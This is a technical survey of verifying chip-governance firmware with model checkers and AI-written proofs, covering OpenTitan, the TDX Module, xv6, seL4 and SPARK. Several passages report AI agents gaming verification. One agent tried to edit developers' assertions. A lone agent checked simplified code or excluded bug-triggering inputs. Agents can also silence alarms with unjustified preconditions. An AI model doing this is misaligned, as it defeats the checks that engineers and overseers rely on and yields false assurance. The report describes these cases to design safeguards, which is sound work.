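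### Tests on OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best available test of these methods, because they do what a governance scheme needs its root of trust to do and their RTL is public. OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks, and Caliptra is built into data-centre chips. However, some published scores on OpenTitan are misleading.

Many of the flaws used to test AI detectors come from hacking competitions, whose organisers plant them in a public chip design and challenge teams to find them. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 such flaws from three competitions held in 2025. Detectors based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found up to 83 per cent of them. But the detectors could compare the code with the original, using either a list of differences or a search of the public repository, so a planted flaw was visible as a changed line. When the researchers rewrote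 parts of the code without altering its function, detection fell by half with a tenth of the rewriting applied, and by 79 per cent with all of it. The fall may exaggerate how much the detectors relied on the original, because the rewriting also deliberately hid security clues that an honest reviewer would use. Still, a new licence block has no public original for comparison, so the 83 per cent figure is very weak evidence of how well these detectors would find flaws in one.

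False alarms are another problem. Zheng and colleagues report results for MARVEL, a group of agents that searched one of these flawed chips with several security tools. Of its 51 reports, 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 described problems that did not exist. Paria and colleagues, who competed on flawed OpenTitan designs in 2024 and 2025, handled false alarms by treating all language model output as a suspicion until a simulation or a formal trace confirmed it.

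Testing agents on unknown flaws avoids the problem that the original design is public. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on the current code of several roots of trust, including the top level of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, which has 100 files and 23,500 lines of RTL. Each agent received a summary of the design and a threat model of at most 90 lines. One agent examined each file, and a sceptical reviewer discarded findings that the code did not support. Another agent then had to reproduce each remaining flaw in simulation, and an automatic check rejected any demonstration that altered the design.

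The agents reproduced all five remaining findings, and OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed each as a previously unknown, security-relevant bug. The scan cost $146 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the maintainers have fixed the bugs, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are. Their definition of "security-relevant" includes missing defences that matter only against someone who can attack the chip physically, as the owner of a governed chip can.

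The simulations covered single modules, as in the NVDLA study, but here the maintainers could judge whether a fault mattered in the complete chip. A single scan gives no estimate of how many flaws it missed. At this price, designers can afford to repeat the scan with several models before every tape-out. If the design is public, owners can also run scans throughout the chip's working life, using better models each year. But a flaw that only next year's model can find will already be in the silicon by then, so designers have good reason to prove that the design obeys the few most important rules and use scans for everything else.

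## Checking production firmware with automatic verifiers

On chips already in use, the licence check would run in firmware. Engineers write most firmware in C, which lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Automatic verifiers apply the methods of hardware model checking to C code.

The engineer usually checks one function at a time, writing a precondition that describes what may be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it returns. The inputs are symbolic, which means that the tool reasons about all their possible values at once. CBMC, a bounded model checker, looks for inputs that meet the precondition but violate the postcondition. It works like a bounded search on RTL, but copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times instead of copying the circuit for each clock tick. KLEE, a symbolic-execution engine, follows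 the program's paths one by one and records which inputs lead down each. Both tools can also check for memory-access errors even if the engineer writes no rule for them.

Firmware also uses hardware that its C code does not describe, such as clocks and special processor instructions. Engineers replace each of these with a model written in C, starting with one that may return any value. As with the simplified signature check in the RTL proofs, a proof that succeeds with this model also holds for the real hardware. If the tool raises false alarms, the engineer narrows the model just enough to exclude the behaviour that caused them.

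### A harness for the licence firmware

A proof harness is a small program that sets up the symbolic inputs and stored state, calls the function and checks the result. The harness below checks that the firmware refuses bad licences. Licences in this example carry an expiry time as well as a nonce. Functions whose names begin with `any_` return a symbolic value that represents every possible value, and `assume` makes the tool ignore cases where its condition is false.

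```
uint64_t last;                     // latest clock reading

uint64_t read_clock(void) {        // model of the hardware clock
  uint64_t t = any_u64();
  assume(t >= last);               // added after a false alarm
  last = t;
  return t;
}

bool signature_ok(const licence_t *l) {
  return any_bool();               // model of the signature check
}

void harness(void) {
  // Setup: any message, any stored state, any time
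  size_t len = any_size();
  assume(len <= MAX_MESSAGE);
  licence_t *lic = any_bytes(len);
  st = any_state();
  last = any_u64();

  // Precondition: the licence is bad in at least one way
  assume(valid_state(&st));
  assume(len != sizeof(licence_t)                  // malformed
      || lic->expiry <= last                       // expired
      || memcmp(lic->nonce, st.nonce, 16) != 0);   // replayed
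  uint32_t before = st.allowance;

  // Call the real firmware
  int result = install_licence(lic, len);

  // Postcondition: refused, and nothing gained
  assert(result != LICENCE_OK);
  assert(st.allowance == before);
  assert(valid_state(&st));
}
```

The second assertion catches firmware that adds to the allowance before returning an error because the licence has expired. The tool's built-in memory checks catch firmware that copies the message into a fixed-size buffer before checking the message's length. Because the model of the signature check can return either valid or invalid, the firmware has to reject a stale licence even if its signature is genuine.

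Without the marked line, the tool would report that the firmware accepts an expired licence, because the clock in the model could run backwards. Clocks don't normally do that, so an engineer would add the line and the alarm would disappear. But if the chip's owner can reset the clock by cutting the power, the attack is real and the new line hides it. Every refinement of a hardware model assumes there is something the owner cannot do, so someone who knows the circuit should approve it.

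The harness would pass firmware that refuses every licence, so engineers need a second harness to show that a valid licence can succeed. The first harness would also pass firmware that never replaces its nonce, because a reused licence would still match the stored nonce and so fall outside the precondition. To catch this flaw, a harness can submit the same licence twice and require the second attempt to fail, assuming that the random-number generator supplies a new value in between.

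### What it cost to check Intel's TDX Module

The best test of automatic verifiers on commercial firmware is *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (Beyer, Chien et al., 2026), by researchers at LMU Munich, Intel and National Taiwan University. It applied six verifiers to the TDX Module, the firmware behind Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, which isolate confidential virtual machines from the software that runs the server. The module must treat requests from that software as hostile, much as licence firmware must treat requests from a chip's owner.

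The module offers 77 functions to the host and 31 to the virtual machines. The researchers chose 16 of the host functions and 6 of the virtual machine functions, covering every class of function and every stage in the life of the module and its virtual machines. They derived three kinds of rule from the written specification. A function must reject each type of bad input with the right error code, leave certain registers unchanged, and be able to finish with each of its listed status codes. They also placed markers in the code to see how far each tool got. This produced 418 verification tasks, and each tool had an hour of processor time and 30 gigabytes of memory per task.

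Between them, the six tools solved 245 of the tasks, or 59 per cent. KLEE solved 237 and CBMC 117, while three of the tools solved none. The tools solved all 13 tasks for one function that configures keys, but only 5 of 10 for the function that produces attestation reports and 5 of 25 for one that reclaims memory pages. Some tasks only tested whether a tool could reach a particular line, so 59 per cent is not the share of security rules that the tools proved.

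The project took ten to twelve person-months, or about half a month per function. At that rate the other 86 functions would take one engineer more than three years, although later functions could reuse many of the models. Simpler checks are much quicker. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, wrote 73 harnesses for four embedded operating systems in an average of 87 minutes each. The harnesses ran in about a minute and found 74 per cent of 89 known memory errors that the researchers had put back into the code. Memory safety means the same thing in every program, so nobody had to work out rules from a specification. The difference suggests that most of the time on the TDX Module went into the rules, the hardware models and problems with the tools, and much less into writing the calls and set-up code.

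### Why the tools failed

Hardware dependence, the obstacle engineers mention most often, turned out to be manageable. Beyer and colleagues translated ordinary processor instructions into equivalent C, let special TDX instructions return any value, and used ordinary variables to represent memory that earlier boot stages fill in. Most of these first models were good enough for the chosen rules. Intel's programmers had already put hardware access into separate functions, so the researchers could replace those functions without changing the rest of the code.

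Accounting for hostile inputs mostly took human time. For each function, the researchers had to list every way a request could be wrong and find the required response in the specification, using their best interpretation where the specification was ambiguous.

Stored state caused more trouble for the tools. The result of a call depends on the state left by earlier calls, so a harness has to describe every valid state, including large tables. Automatic C verifiers generally can't handle conditions that apply to every entry in a table, so the researchers wrote loops that check the entries one at a time. In about 30 per cent of the tests of whether a tool could get through the set-up and reach the function, no tool did.

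The results also depended on how the harness filled a data structure with symbolic values, a detail that has nothing to do with security. The tools solved 41 tasks when the harness filled the structure byte by byte, 2 when it did so field by field, and 245 when it used each tool's built-in command, where one existed.

The three tools that solved nothing failed largely because of ordinary firmware coding practices. Firmware often uses nested unions, a C construct that lets code read the same bits in several ways, for example as one 64-bit number and as a set of small fields. One verifier, UAutomizer, could not process nested unions and failed on every task. Firmware also uses compiler instructions to fix the position of each field in memory, and includes its own versions of standard functions such as memory copying, often in assembly language that verifiers do not recognise.

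A verifier that misreads the code may give a false proof, which is worse than the time lost to a crash. The TDX attestation report, which Beyer and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, has a 239-byte field followed by 17 reserved bytes. Many compilers would insert gaps without an instruction to pack the fields together. CBMC, one of the two most successful tools, mishandled this instruction in some structures, so it could have analyzed the wrong bytes.

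Designers of new licence firmware can avoid many of these problems by writing plainer C. They can also publish the specification in machine-readable form, as Arm does for its equivalent of the TDX Module, so that a program can generate the preconditions and postconditions. Neither option is available for the large body of firmware already on today's accelerators.

### What Intel has reported since

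Several of the verifiers' developers are now fixing these faults. *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, April 2026) reports that Intel and its partners contributed the TDX tasks to the annual software verification competition, which created a firmware track and adopted a standard command for filling structures with symbolic values. Intel and its partners also added small tests to catch tools that silently misread firmware code.

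Intel has also checked sequences of calls as well as single functions, like the two submissions needed to expose a replayed licence. With researchers at Princeton, it checked eight sequences, such as creating and destroying a virtual machine, that use 25 functions in total. When the tools had to analyse every function in full, all eight ran past a two-hour limit. The researchers therefore verified each function separately and replaced it with a summary of what it requires and guarantees. The tool then checked that each call left the system in a state that met the next call's requirements, and all eight proofs succeeded.

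For licence firmware, a summary of the installation function might state that an accepted licence raises the allowance by the signed amount and replaces the nonce. The tool could then check restarts, updates and repeated submissions without reanalysing the function each time.

Huang writes that Intel is "exploring" AI-assisted harness generation, but reports no results from it.

### Which parts a coding agent could take over

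The most direct attempt so far is a master's thesis at LMU Munich. Wildberger (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview existing harnesses as examples and had it write new ones. Each new harness had to compile, then work with the tool that extracts verification tasks, and finally produce a task that CBMC could at least start. The model learned to write harnesses that compiled, but only two of nine configurations passed the last test. The 430-page specification did not fit into the model's input window, and single runs used up to 46 million tokens. Wildberger used a small model and allowed it only five rounds of repair, so the result is weak evidence about what current agents can do.

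Agents do much better when conventional software directs them. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) describes a system for checking memory safety in embedded operating systems. A conventional program determines what the verification harness needs next, such as a build setting, a limit on a loop or a model of a missing function. It gives GPT-5.3-Codex that one job and checks the answer before using it. On 57 functions with 60 known vulnerabilities, 93 per cent of the harnesses compiled and tested the intended code, compared with 32 per cent for a Codex agent working alone. AutoSOUP exposed 40 of the vulnerabilities, while the lone agent exposed 17. The lone agent often checked a simplified copy of the code or ruled out the inputs that would have triggered the flaw.

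Each AutoSOUP harness cost about $3 and took a little over two hours. Amazon engineers once reported that verifying 1,500 lines of code took about one person-month. At AutoSOUP's average of 126 lines per component, 1,500 lines would cost roughly $36 and take just over a day of machine time. On FreeRTOS, the only system that came with expert-written harnesses, AutoSOUP's harnesses covered a similar share of the code. Harness generation succeeded more often with stronger models. The success rate was 93 per cent with GPT-5.3-Codex, and 78 and 49 per cent with two open models tested on a smaller set.

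Given these results, memory-safety harnesses are the easiest job to hand over to an agent. For licence-specific rules, an agent could still write the set-up code and the calls, but people should write or at least approve the postconditions.

Hardware models are harder to check. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna write models of missing software functions and refine them after false alarms. In one example, the real function should turn any number into one between 0 and 10. The agent's first model could return anything, and the verifier raised an alarm about −67. The second model was limited to values between −10 and 10, which led to an alarm about −4. The third allowed −10 as the only negative value. This also caused an alarm, which was false for most inputs, but the real function does return −10 for one input,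 −32,768, because of arithmetic overflow. The fourth model kept that case, and running the original code confirmed the bug.

If the agent had excluded all negative numbers, the alarm and the bug would both have disappeared. To prevent this, the system accepts a narrower model only after a verifier has compared it with the original function and found nothing that the model leaves out. The system exposed all three historical bugs that the researchers chose from curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. After the developers' fixes, CBMC proved the libuv code safe but reached no verdict on the other two. The agent also tried to edit the developers' assertions, so the researchers gave it read-only access to the project.

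A hardware clock or a special instruction may have no C code to compare with the model. A chip manufacturer has the RTL and could check the model against it, at least for digital logic. An outside auditor usually has only a manual, so an agent's hardware models would need human review or tests on real chips.

Constraints on valid states suit agents better because, as with invariants for RTL, a tool can prove them before using them. For `valid_state`, the verifier has to check that the boot code establishes the condition and that every function preserves it. The tools still handle large tables poorly.

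Slicing, which means removing code that cannot affect the rule, hardly needs a language model. HarnessForge, the tool that prepared the TDX tasks, already does this automatically and cut the code by 60 per cent on average. A smarter version would also use the rule itself. For instance, if a request is invalid and the function should return early, the code after that return doesn't matter. Beyer and colleagues tried this by hand on one task that had been unsolved after an hour, and it was then solved in seconds. Huang lists this kind of slicing among the features Intel is adding to its tools. Agents could help program such features and repair the verifiers, but every change to a verifier could introduce an error that leads to false proofs.

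### Assumptions about the caller

An agent can remove almost any alarm by adding a precondition. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that reads four bytes from memory, which is safe only if its callers always supply at least four bytes. The verifier checks the function without its callers, so it can't determine whether they do. The paper's system, BMC-Agent, therefore looks for a caller that violates the proposed precondition and rejects the precondition if it finds one. In 611 rounds of refinement on an operating system written largely by AI, it rejected 95 proposed preconditions.

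BMC-Agent cost about 15 cents per function on that system and produced 43 reports, 21 of which were real bugs. On 29 Linux driver tasks with a known reachable error, it found the error in 18, while the same verifier without agents found it in 10. Its findings have led to 14 accepted fixes in Linux. These are good results for finding bugs, but many of the preconditions depend on how existing callers behave.

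Licence firmware cannot rely on this, because the chip's owner controls the driver and can break a precondition that every known driver respects. AutoSOUP found 20 new vulnerabilities, and maintainers fixed four of them without listing them as security flaws, because an attacker would first have to take over the application on the device. The owner of a governed chip already has that control. For functions that the owner can call, the tools should therefore reject every precondition on the message and allow only those on stored state that the firmware protects.

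The TDX proofs and the agent systems mainly cover one sequence of instructions running at a time. An accelerator has many control processors, and two of them might read the same allowance before either has reduced it. Intel lists concurrency as future work, and AutoSOUP excludes programs in which several tasks share memory. The TDX study also left out rules about how secret information may flow, and a firmware module that holds attestation keys would need such rules. Engineers can state them in a proof assistant, but they have traditionally had to write the proofs by hand.

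## Firmware and kernel proofs written by AI agents

Writing proofs by hand in a proof assistant takes a lot of expert labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people worldwide can do it, and argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs needed to remove them. Developers also have little reason to pay for proofs because users tend to bear the cost of bugs. A governed chip is an extreme case because its owner gains from a bug while the public is harmed. During 2026, several groups had AI agents write the proofs, and one of them proved a theorem about a complete operating-system kernel.

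### How an agent and a proof assistant work together

Suppose engineers write the licence firmware as a function called `step`. It takes the current state and an event, such as an incoming message, and returns the new state and a list of actions. In Rocq (formerly Coq), the central rule might be:

```
Theorem no_free_allowance : forall s event s' actions,
  step s event = (s', actions) ->
  allowance s' > allowance s ->
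  exists lic, event = Licence lic /\ accepts lic (nonce s).
```

In words, a step raises the allowance only if the event is a licence that is acceptable for the current nonce. Under a separate definition, `accepts`, a licence is acceptable if it has a valid signature, the right nonce and an expiry time in the future.

A person proves this by entering commands called tactics, each of which replaces the goal with simpler ones. The first tactic might split the proof into one case for each type of event. In most cases the allowance stays the same or falls, which contradicts the third line, so only the licence case takes much work. Rocq uses the tactics to build a complete formal proof, and its small trusted checker verifies every step.

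An agent revises a failed proof much as it debugs a program. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a loop built around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent reads the source files and writes a whole proof. If the proof assistant Rocq rejects it, Aria returns the line where it failed, the error message and the goal left to prove at that point, and the agent tries again, up to 30 times. Aria also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some proof searches never end.

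Other tools leave the proof steps to automatic solvers. One example is GNATprove, which checks programs written in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language for critical systems. The agent writes the program with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, and GNATprove turns these into logical formulas called proof obligations. When a solver fails to prove one, the agent receives an error message, often with a counterexample.

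People have to read the theorem, the definitions it relies on and any axioms, but they don't have to read the proof, however long or clumsy, because the checker accepts only valid steps. If `accepts` were true of every message, for example, the theorem above would hold but the firmware would be worthless. *LARK* (2026), which describes a similar loop for AI-written GPU programs, points out that an agent that writes both the theorem and the proof must be trusted to get the theorem right. LARK takes its theorem from the task before the program arrives, so an agent's mistake can only make a proof fail.

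Under an international agreement, two rival states could agree on a theorem a few pages long and each check an AI-written proof of it on its own computers, without having to trust the chip maker, the AI company or each other. An AI-written review of the same firmware would still require such trust.

In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described using Claude Code to formalise a research paper in Lean. The agent completed many difficult steps, but the work probably took longer than it would have by hand, and the definitions still needed a careful audit.

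### What seL4 cost

The usual human baseline is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system kernel). In 2009, its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that about 8,500 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. Heiser (2026), one of those developers, still describes the breadth and depth of seL4's verification as unrivalled.

The proof of the seL4 kernel itself took 11 person-years, and people wrote 165,000 lines of proof, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). The often-quoted totals of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines also include work on reusable tools and libraries, and lines that people didn't write. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years including design and coding, and estimates that a repeat would take fewer than 10. Without the one-off tools, the kernel cost less than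 $400 per line of code, according to *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level, which would give less assurance. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

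Code length is a poor guide to how much work a proof takes. *Benchmarking Crimes* gives the example of a sorting function. A specification might require only a list of the right length in increasing order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A better specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which makes the proof longer although the code is unchanged. In one study of Isabelle proofs, proof size grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement being proved.

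If proof effort grows with the square of specification size, dividing firmware into independent modules saves a lot of work. With k equal modules, each needs 1/k² of the original effort, so together they need 1/k of it, and four modules would ideally need a quarter. In practice, the work of proving that the modules fit together reduces the saving. The developers of seL4 could divide their kernel very little because almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. Licence firmware should divide more easily, since its message parser, allowance counter and updater depend little on one another.

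### A theorem about the xv6 kernel

The largest test so far used xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it with Claude Code in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It runs on several processor cores at once, handles interrupts and keeps a file system that must survive power cuts. Its developers did not write it to be verified, and the researchers changed very little apart from fixing bugs.

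The main theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the console can show only `hello world` or one of a short list of errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of them, and files that persist after a restart. To prove it, the agents had to show that the kernel maintains its internal rules at every instruction, that ordinary programs cannot corrupt its memory, and that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment.

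Power failure is particularly relevant to a governed chip because its owner can cut the power at any time, such as just after the chip has done some work but before the firmware records the reduced allowance. A proof of this type covers every moment when the power could fail, while ordinary tests try only a few. It does not cover voltage glitches, because the proof's model includes only a clean loss of power.

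The theorem applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, running on a model of the hardware, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The model starts from Sail, a formal description of the RISC-V instruction set that the standard's organisation adopted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added eight cores, shared memory, a disk controller and other devices. Verifying the compiled bytes would be an advantage for governance firmware. The manufacturer signs the compiled file and secure boot checks it, so the chip could load the same bytes that were verified.

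### How the agents divided the proof

To keep such a proof manageable, the researchers used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns certain registers and memory. A function may change only what it owns, and taking a lock temporarily gives it ownership of the data that lock protects. This method revealed a bug in which a function changed a field while holding the wrong lock. The agent could not complete the proof because the function never owned the field.

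Each kernel function has four files: its specification, facts about its compiled instructions, its proof, and a link to the proofs of the functions it calls. This division let the agents work in parallel and made clear which files they should not edit. Most of the specifications don't need to be trusted, because the top-level proof fails if two of them don't fit together.

The development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of these, and agents wrote the other 1.27 million. To understand what the console theorem means, a reader has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and the Sail model, which is about 21,000 lines. Auditing these is still substantial work, but they make up less than 2 per cent of the total.

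The proof also relies on the hardware model, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested that model. They ran 77 small programs to compare it with an emulator, a physical RISC-V chip and a simulated open-source processor, where each had the relevant devices. The tests exposed 35 discrepancies, many of them harmless. In one serious case, the model's disk always completed requests in order, while the emulator's sometimes did not. The researchers corrected the model, which required changes to the disk driver's proof.

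The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its `grep` program. Three show what testing can miss:

- The boot code failed to turn on a memory-management setting. The emulator that developers used for testing turns it on by default, but hardware that follows the standard would not.
- The kernel could start a program while the processor still held old instructions from a previous program in its cache.
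- Two processes that deleted and created files at the same moment could leave a file record unusable until the next restart.

The official Sail model also had a bug that let one core restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted. The model's developers confirmed the bug. A similar flaw in the silicon of a shared control processor could restore access to memory that the licence firmware had blocked.

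### What the xv6 proof cost

The project took 102 days from the first idea, including the time to build the framework. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts with a median length of 13 words, many as simple as an instruction to finish one function's proof. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. These counts are slightly low because about 9 per cent of the session records are missing. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the researchers also rented servers. The flat-rate subscription price probably understates the computing cost, since the agents processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all from a cache.

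Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the method, chose the main abstractions and worked out which function should own which shared data. The agents wrote the proofs and drafted most of the intermediate specifications. For the file system, the agents first described every operation in terms of bytes on the disk and struggled to make progress. They finished only after the researchers insisted that they describe operations in terms of files and directories instead. The most capable model, Claude Fable, planned large changes and passed individual proofs to the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

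Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, 102 days comes to about seven person-months, roughly a twentieth of the 11 person-years for seL4. The comparison is loose. The seL4 proof shows that every operation matches an abstract specification, which is more than xv6's theorem requires of the kernel's operations. But the original seL4 proof assumed the compiler was correct, and it covered only one core with no devices writing directly to memory. The xv6 team also had existing libraries and two very experienced researchers, so a chip company with ordinary engineers would probably save less effort.

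Maintaining a proof may matter even more than writing the first one. Any change to xv6's source moves addresses in the compiled file and breaks proofs throughout the project. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, an agent needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts to repair the proofs, and the worst case took 12.2 hours. When people maintained the seL4 proof, one change to less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. The flexHEG proposal would require firmware updates about every three months, so proofs could hardly keep up if each repair took a year.

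Checking the finished proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core virtual machine, so a regulator could run the check before each release. An agent later moved everything from Rocq to Lean with much less supervision, which halved the length of the proof and made it about five times as fast to check.

### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem restricts what xv6 may print, but they did not prove that the system keeps making progress. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem. Progress needs a different type of proof because no finite run can show that a system fails to make progress. A process might still get its turn, however long it has waited.

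If the firmware stalls in a licence block built into silicon, the gate stays shut and the chip sits idle. That could halt an expensive training run, and in an agreement between rival states it might look like sabotage. A stall is more dangerous in the version for existing chips, where firmware has to slow the chip down when a licence expires. If the task that checks the time never runs, the chip carries on computing. An owner could look for inputs that keep the control processor busy with other tasks. Designers can reduce this risk with a hardware timer that stops the chip unless the firmware regularly resets it.

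The theorem also does not show that one process's data cannot leak to another, a property called non-interference. Proving that requires showing that two runs differing only in a secret look the same to other processes. The xv6 proof shows that ordinary programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, so it would help to protect an allowance counter. But a theorem of this kind can hold even if the kernel gives one process a page of memory that still contains another's data. If that page held the chip's attestation key, the owner could use the key to sign false reports.

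Confidentiality would also protect the chip's owner. A guarantee processor may read the weights of a valuable model, and a company or state would want to know that rules loaded by a regulator could not copy those weights. The public-key licence check holds no secrets and does not need confidentiality.

People have already proved non-interference for seL4, so the gap in xv6 is not due to a limit of proof assistants. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that even with such a proof, one program's memory accesses change what is in the processor's cache, and another program can detect the change by timing its own accesses.

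### Security software in Ada/SPARK

The xv6 study concerned an existing kernel. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026), who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write new security software and prove it as they went. The agents, first OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote cryptography, network protocols and a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations across 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations were for a data structure that a person had written.

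Some of those obligations establish full functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model requires. For most of the collection, the proofs rule out only run-time errors: arithmetic overflow, access outside an array and use of uninitialised data.

| Software | What GNATprove established | Main additional check |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashes, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Full correctness | Published test values |
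| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM post-quantum key exchange | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| Ed25519, ML-DSA and XMSS signatures | No run-time errors | Published test values |
| LMS signatures | No run-time errors; a fresh key's signature verifies | Published test values |
| Certificate parsing | Correct reading of the format | Unit tests |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH protocols | No run-time errors | Connections to other software |

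For a licence scheme, a proof that the firmware has no run-time errors would rule out an owner taking it over with a malformed message, but would not show that it rejects a forged licence. Even a signature check that accepts every message can be free of run-time errors. None of the complete signature schemes in the collection has a full correctness proof, although they are the part a licence block most needs proved correct. Tests against published values and other software caught errors that the proofs had missed.

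Philipp reports that ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and an SSH prototype needed about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of model use. The supervisor chose between approaches and reviewed the results but wrote no code, annotations or proof steps. The automatic solvers could not settle two facts about the arrangement of bits and bytes, so the agent proved them in Isabelle.

The paper's claim of a 20-fold to 40-fold saving in labour rests on one comparison. A junior SPARK developer took about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable FrodoKEM implementation. The agent's version took roughly six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40, or about 20 if review and preparation are counted. Both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors. An expert would presumably have been faster than the junior developer, and proving full correctness might have taken the agent much longer.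 The result is good evidence that this type of proof now takes little human labour, but the exact factor isn't very meaningful.

These proofs also cover only the source code, so a compiler bug could produce a program that lacks the proven properties. However, the messaging client shows that verified components can form a working system on bare hardware, which is how a guarantee processor would run.

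### When people supply the theorem

Kan and colleagues tested Aria only on proving statements that had already been chosen. They took Iris, the Rocq library for concurrent programs on which the xv6 proof builds, and removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its four core modules but kept the statements. Using Claude Opus 4.7, Aria proved every lemma, 79.2 per cent of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Earlier systems for Rocq had typically proved between 12 and 48 per cent of their test theorems.

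Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. The researchers cut off its access to the internet and the project's history, and they found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the Lean version of Iris. It proved them all in under two hours, although Rocq proofs of closely related facts already existed. Aria then proved 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust's standard libraries, including locks and shared counters. Similar reasoning would apply to two control processors trying to spend the same allowance.

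Open models could write the shorter proofs. Kimi K2.6 proved all 40 lemmas from one Iris file but took about seven times as long as Opus. Elsewhere in the library, it often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus wrote some of more than 200. The gap need not be a problem for a state that refuses to use an American model, because it can check somebody else's proof without AI.

Work on seL4 itself has used much smaller models. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about 7 billion parameters to suggest one proof step at a time. Their program runs each suggestion in Isabelle, repairs rejected steps by trying other tactics or lemmas, and abandons a branch if it finds a counterexample. If the search gets stuck, a conventional automatic prover tries to finish the proof. The system proved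 up to 77.6 per cent of a set of seL4 theorems, compared with under 10 per cent for an earlier project with trained models. Experts who worked alongside it spent an average of 71.1 per cent less effort writing proofs.

A second project, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. The two projects used different selections of theorems, so their percentages do not show which method is better. A chip maker could run models of this size on its own computers, which may appeal to a company that will not send confidential firmware to an outside service.

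In all of these tests the theorem already existed. For a new system, somebody also has to find the intermediate facts the main proof needs, such as invariants. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, people spent about 80 per cent of their effort establishing invariants. Aria's success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of a firmware project that an agent could complete.

### From Rocq to a microcontroller

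A proof about firmware written in Rocq is useful only if the firmware can run on the chip. *From Rocq to Metal* (Bergeron and Gorna, 2026) describes a way to run such firmware on small security microcontrollers. The work comes from Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. Its examples are the most similar to licence firmware, although it does not study AI-written proofs.

The firmware has the same form as the `step` function above. Rocq converts the function into Scheme, a simple programming language, and a compiler turns the Scheme code into compact instructions for a small interpreter on the device. An ordinary Rust program around the interpreter receives messages and carries out the resulting actions.

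Bergeron and Gorna tested eight small programs, each with 105 to 243 lines of program and specification and 35 to 313 lines of proof. One manages a PIN and has a 35-line proof that its counter never rises without a successful check. The rule for the allowance is nearly the same, with "licence" in place of "PIN". Another manages firmware updates and has a 71-line proof that an old version cannot return and that a working version always remains. A third parses a message and shows the user exactly the fields that the device will sign.

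All eight fit in 50 kilobytes of memory. For most of them, the interpreter executed between 155 and 589 times as many instructions as ordinary Rust. This overhead matters little for a licence check that runs once a day, but it is too high for a processor that inspects every packet from an AI chip.

The proof covers the logic in Rocq. It does not yet cover the compiler, the interpreter or the Rust program around them, and it relies on assumptions about hash functions and other cryptography. Xv6 shows how to remove the need to trust the compiler, but this requires a far longer proof.

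### How close these systems are to a guarantee processor

| System | Size | What people or agents proved | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 8,500 lines of C | Match with a full specification; later, confidentiality and integrity | 11 person-years by people |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Kernel safety and console output, for the compiled file | 102 days by two researchers with agents |
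| Ada/SPARK collection | 77,700 lines | Mostly no run-time errors; full correctness for some components | About 16 supervised hours for three modules |
| Ledger examples | 105–243 lines each | Key rules of each program, in Rocq | 35–313 lines of proof each |

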